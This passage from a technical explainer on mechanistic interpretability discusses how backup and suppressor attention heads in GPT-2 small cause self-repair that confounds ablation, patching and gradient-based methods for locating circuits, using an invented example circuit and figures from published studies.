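| Delete the backup | 2.0 | 0.2 | What does the backup add while the copier works? |
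| Delete the suppressor | 3.2 | −1.0 | How much does the suppressor take off Mary's lead? |
| Delete the copier and the backup | 0 | 2.2 | How much of the lead depends on having at least one of them? |
| Delete the copier, freeze both other heads | −0.8 | 3.0 | How much did the copier itself write? |
| Delete the copier, freeze only the backup | 0.2 | 2.0 | What is the backup's reaction worth? (2.0 − 1.0) |
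| Delete the copier, freeze only the suppressor | 0.2 | 2.0 | What is the suppressor's reaction worth? (2.0 − 1.0) |

The copier's direct effect is 3.0, but deleting it lowers the total by only 1.0. The suppressor stops subtracting 1.0 and the backup adds another 1.0, so each supplies half of the self-repair. In GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues estimated the negative heads' share at 39 percent.

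### Four mistakes

The most obvious mistake is to call the copier unimportant. A researcher who deleted each head in turn and kept only those whose deletion at least halved the margin would discard the copier. If the backup rose to 2.2 instead of 1.2, deleting the copier would not reduce the margin at all, even though the copier had supplied 3.0 of the 3.2 in Mary's favour.

The same search would miss the backup, because deleting it from the intact model costs only 0.2. Deleting it after the copier costs 1.2.

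The suppressor would look like a fault, since the model does better on this prompt without it. But if the copier had copied John by mistake, deleting the suppressor would make the mistake worse. The suppressor also lowers Mary's score only when the copier is present, so if the copier has already been deleted, deleting the suppressor changes nothing.

An unchanged output after deleting a head doesn't prove that the head didn't choose the name. Lincroft and colleagues, writing about methods for non-experts, say that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. But if the model has a redundant head, the information may have been in the patched component as well.

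*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot would kill him. Stopping one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither caused his death. A backup head is more like a second soldier who fires only if the first doesn't. In that case the first soldier killed the prisoner, but the prisoner would still have died if the first soldier had been stopped.

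A large direct effect doesn't prove that a head chose the name, either. In GPT-2 small, the name movers copied John when Wang and colleagues reversed the signals from the S-inhibition heads. So one head can write a name that other heads selected, and measuring direct effects identifies only the head that wrote it.

### Redundant heads as an OR gate

Two heads that can each supply the answer resemble an OR gate in logic, which is on as long as at least one input is on. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this idea to sort the connections in a circuit. Besides OR gates, they describe AND gates, which need every input, and what they call ADDER gates, in which each input contributes its own share.

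Each direction of activation patching misses a different kind of gate. Noising, which works like a deletion, puts a component's output from an altered prompt into the original run. Denoising puts the component's output from the original prompt into the altered run. Noising one input of an OR gate changes nothing because the other input still works, and denoising one input of an AND gate changes nothing because the other input is still missing.

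Automated searches mostly use noising, and they can find half of an OR gate without showing that there is another half:

1. The search deletes head A. The output stays the same, so the search discards A and leaves it deleted.
2. The search deletes head B. Without A, the output collapses, so the search keeps B.

A search that began with B would have kept A. Two researchers could therefore name different heads as the one that copies Mary, and both circuits would reproduce the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues looked for this variation by running each search method 30 times with different random seeds. On the names task, they used a method called EdgePruning to find circuits of 1,000 connections. Two circuits found with noising alone differed by about 90 more connections, on average, than two found with noising and denoising combined.

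The combined method also assigns each connection to a type of gate. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. To test these labels in GPT-2 small, the researchers removed either one or two connections into the same component. Removing one did about as much damage as removing two at AND gates, and very little damage at OR gates. The OR result partly follows from the method itself, which gives that label to connections that noising failed to find. A more informative result is that the inputs to an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same role in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while AND gates usually combined different roles.

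Removing a combined circuit from the model hurt performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, which suggests that the combined circuit contained more of the redundant parts. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, and Chen and colleagues say their contribution is mainly theoretical.

The combined method would still miss the backup in the invented circuit, because denoising inserts only the 0.2 that the backup wrote in the intact run. An OR gate describes two heads that both already do the job in the intact run, but this backup contributes mostly after the copier is deleted. The gates also don't separate support from suppression, because the method measures how far the output moves and ignores the direction. Inserting or deleting the suppressor's output would change the margin by 1.0 either way, so the method could label the suppressor an ordinary ADDER input.

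### When a head's effect depends on other heads

Noising and denoising, the two directions of patching, measure different things even for a single head. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that noising measures the effect that denoising measures plus an interaction, the part of the head's effect that depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

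In the invented circuit, for example, suppose an altered prompt that doesn't mention Mary has a margin of 0. Inserting the copier's original output raises that margin by the full 3.0, because the suppressor and the backup have no "Mary" to attend to and so don't react. Noising the copier in the original run lowers the margin by only 1.0.

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect = 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0

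The gap exists because the later heads respond to the copier only when they receive its output and Mary was mentioned earlier. If their response to the copier didn't depend on the rest of the prompt, the two directions would give the same result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove more generally that the interaction is zero if everything after the head acts as a straight-line function over the range of the experiment. Otherwise, its maximum size depends on how far the patch moves the head's output, how far the change of prompt moves everything else, and how sharply the later computation curves.

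Real name movers show the same pattern. On 1,000 pairs of prompts, denoising the name mover L9H9 raised the margin by 2.575, while noising it lowered the margin by only 0.294. L9H9 ranks first among GPT-2 small's 144 heads by denoising effect and twelfth by noising effect.

Denoising can also miss important heads. Noising ranked all nine of the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads among the 26 most important, but denoising ranked only one of them that high. The altered prompts contained three unrelated names, so these heads had no repeated name to detect. Restoring one head in the chain has little effect when the others have no information about a repeated name to pass on.

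The interaction shows that a head's effect depends on the rest of the model, but not which part matters. To find out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the name movers together and then measured the effect of noising other heads. In the table, a positive effect means the head supports Mary.

| Head | Effect with name movers | Effect without them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 (negative) | −1.25 | +0.27 | +1.52 |
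| L11H2 (backup) | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 |
| L10H2 (backup) | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.26 |
| L10H6 (backup) | | | +0.10 |
| L11H9 (backup) | | | +0.07 |
| L9H0, L10H1, L10H10 (backups) | | | 0.02 or less in size |

The largest change was in a suppressor. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers hardly changed, so on this measure they work alongside the name movers rather than replacing them. Of these three, L9H0 comes too early in the model to react, but the other two are in layer 10 and could have. These figures include every later reaction, so they may not match earlier measurements of what the backups write directly to the logits.

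A positive change can come from either a backup or a suppressor, as the invented circuit also shows. Deleting the copier and the backup together causes a drop 1.0 larger than the sum of their separate drops. Deleting the copier and the suppressor together also gives an excess of 1.0, because the joint drop is 1.0 and the separate drops sum to zero. To tell the two cases apart, one has to compare each head's effect before and after the copier is deleted. The suppressor's effect goes from −1.0 to 0, and the backup's goes from 0.2 to 1.2.

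Larger deletions can be just as hard to interpret. Noising the 26 heads of the names circuit lowered Mary's margin by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise her margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is noised. Neither number is the true contribution of those heads, because their contribution depends on the state of the circuit.

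Tests on artificial models can miss these problems. Researchers often check their circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from programs, because the right circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction anywhere in 99 of 129 such models. A method could therefore do well on such models and still fail on a model whose heads compensate for one another.

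### Gradients can cancel too

Patching every component separately takes too many runs in a large model. Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position to test on a 1,024-token prompt. Many methods therefore estimate the effect of a patch from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a very slight change.

In the invented circuit, the gradient estimate for the copier depends on how the backup reacts. If the backup's output rises evenly as the copier's falls, the estimate is 1.0, the same as the result of deleting the copier. If the backup reacts only when the copier's output is almost gone, a slight change doesn't trigger it and the estimate is 2.0. Neither estimate equals the direct effect of 3.0.

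*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) described an early version of this problem. Suppose a component's direct effect is 3.0 and later reactions to it add −2.9, so its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the reactions by 3 percent, the estimated total falls to 0.013, and a component with a small but real effect seems to have almost none. In Pythia-12B, two of the neurons whose effects were most seriously underestimated by gradients had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects.

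They blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the sizes of the resulting estimates, which disrupts the cancellation but requires one extra backward pass per layer. This helped less when they averaged over many prompts. They were also trying to recover the total effect of a patch, so even with a perfect estimate, a head would count as unimportant if the model fully compensated for its loss.

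Edin and colleagues found another kind of cancellation, which happens inside a single head's attention and needs no backup head. Suppose a name mover gives half its attention to one mention of Mary and half to another. If an experimenter removes the first mention's attention score, softmax moves all the attention to the second mention, and the head still copies Mary. The head's output changes only if the experimenter removes both scores.

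The gradient misses this for the same reason. Write s(j) for the attention weight on position j and g(j) for how much the output would change per unit of weight there. Then:

gradient for the score at j = s(j) × sum over k of s(k) × (g(j) − g(k))

With attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and g equal to 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first mention is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. A small increase in attention to one Mary is offset by an equal decrease in attention to the other, so the effects cancel.

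Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the two largest scores together consistently had more effect than the sum of removing each one separately. Their method, GIM, flattens the attention weights when it calculates the gradient. This gives more weight to positions with different content, which keeps the terms from cancelling. GIM also holds LayerNorm's scaling fixed and corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

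On a standard benchmark of circuit-finding methods, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best other method scored on all the tasks. On the names task in GPT-2 small, however, GIM scored 2.24 and patching each connection separately scored 2.30. GIM assumes that a change in the model would affect all the interacting attention scores at once. Edin and colleagues point out that if a change would affect only one attention score, that score's separate effect is the right thing to measure.

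### Checks for a claim that a head selected the name

Joint deletion is the most direct check for backups. If deleting two heads together causes a much larger drop than the two separate drops added up, neither separate drop measures how far the model relies on having at least one of them. Even GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, so researchers can't test every combination in a large model. Gong and colleagues avoid this by deleting a known set of main heads and then testing the others one by one, but this requires identifying the main heads beforehand. Joint deletion by itself also doesn't show whether a head copied more or suppressed less. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) adds a useful test by measuring the effects of both removing and restoring the same set of heads together.

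Freezing separates what a head wrote from how later heads responded, and it needs only one recorded run and one repeat of the deletion. But it puts the model in a state that wouldn't normally occur. In the invented circuit, the margin falls to −0.8 only because the frozen suppressor keeps lowering a name that nothing is copying any more. Freezing every later component would also make an S-inhibition head seem to have almost no effect, since it acts through the name movers. Kramár and colleagues point out more generally that a component at an earlier token has no direct effect on the prediction, however much the prediction depends on it.

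Graded interventions, which weaken a head step by step, can show whether a backup responds in proportion or switches on at some point. At half strength, the invented copier adds 1.5 and the suppressor subtracts 0.5. If the backup responds in proportion, it adds 0.7 and the margin is 1.7. If it stays at 0.2 until the copier is nearly gone, the margin is 1.2. Complete deletion gives a margin of 1.2 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

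Each extra step needs another run on every prompt. A straight-line change in the margin also doesn't show which head caused it, because a suppressor that suppresses less and a backup that copies more can produce the same slope, so the researcher has to measure them separately. Ahmad and colleagues found nearly straight-line responses on a true-or-false task, but they claim this only for signals between the original value and its opposite, because responses levelled off under stronger interventions.

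The result of deleting a head can depend on what the experimenter replaces its output with, so it is safer to use more than one kind of replacement. Zero ablation, which replaces the output with zeros, needs no matching prompt, but *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score text, warns that it is especially likely to create activations the model would never produce. Using the head's output from a prompt with the opposite answer removes the copied name but also adds a competing one.

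That last replacement gives the clearest result in the invented circuit. If the copier copies John instead, it contributes −3.0 to Mary's margin. The suppressor then lowers John, which adds 1.0, and the backup adds between 0.2 and 1.2. Mary's margin is therefore between −1.8 and −0.8, so John wins even if the backup reacts in full, whereas Mary stayed ahead when the copier was deleted.

Replacements that swap the names also miss some heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names instead of using unrelated ones, the correlation between noising's and denoising's rankings of the heads rose from 0.509 to 0.919. But all four induction heads fell out of noising's top 26, including L5H5, which had ranked second with unrelated names. Each extra kind of replacement also needs carefully matched prompts and another full set of runs.

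If swapping a head's output makes the answer follow the new name, the experiment shows that the head's output can determine the answer, but not that the name was selected in that head. To test that, a researcher has to swap the signals that reach the head while leaving the names in the sentence unchanged, as Wang and colleagues did with the S-inhibition heads. In GPT-2 small, that experiment traced the choice of Mary back from the name movers to the S-inhibition heads. Separate patching experiments traced it further back, to the heads that detect the repeated name.
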